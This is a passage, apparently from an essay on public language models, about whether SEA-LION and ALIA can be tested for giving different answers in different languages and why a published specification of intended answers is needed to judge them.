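SEA-LION and ALIA partly meet the third test, because anyone can download the models and ask them the same question in several languages. Schlag lists SEA-LION among the fully open projects, but the versions built on Google's and Alibaba's models rely on training data that those companies have not published. A tester could find that ALIA answers a question about a disputed referendum differently in Catalan and Spanish, or that SEA-LION does so in Malay and Tamil. Without a published statement of how the model should answer, the tester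 could not show which answer departed from what the public had been promised.
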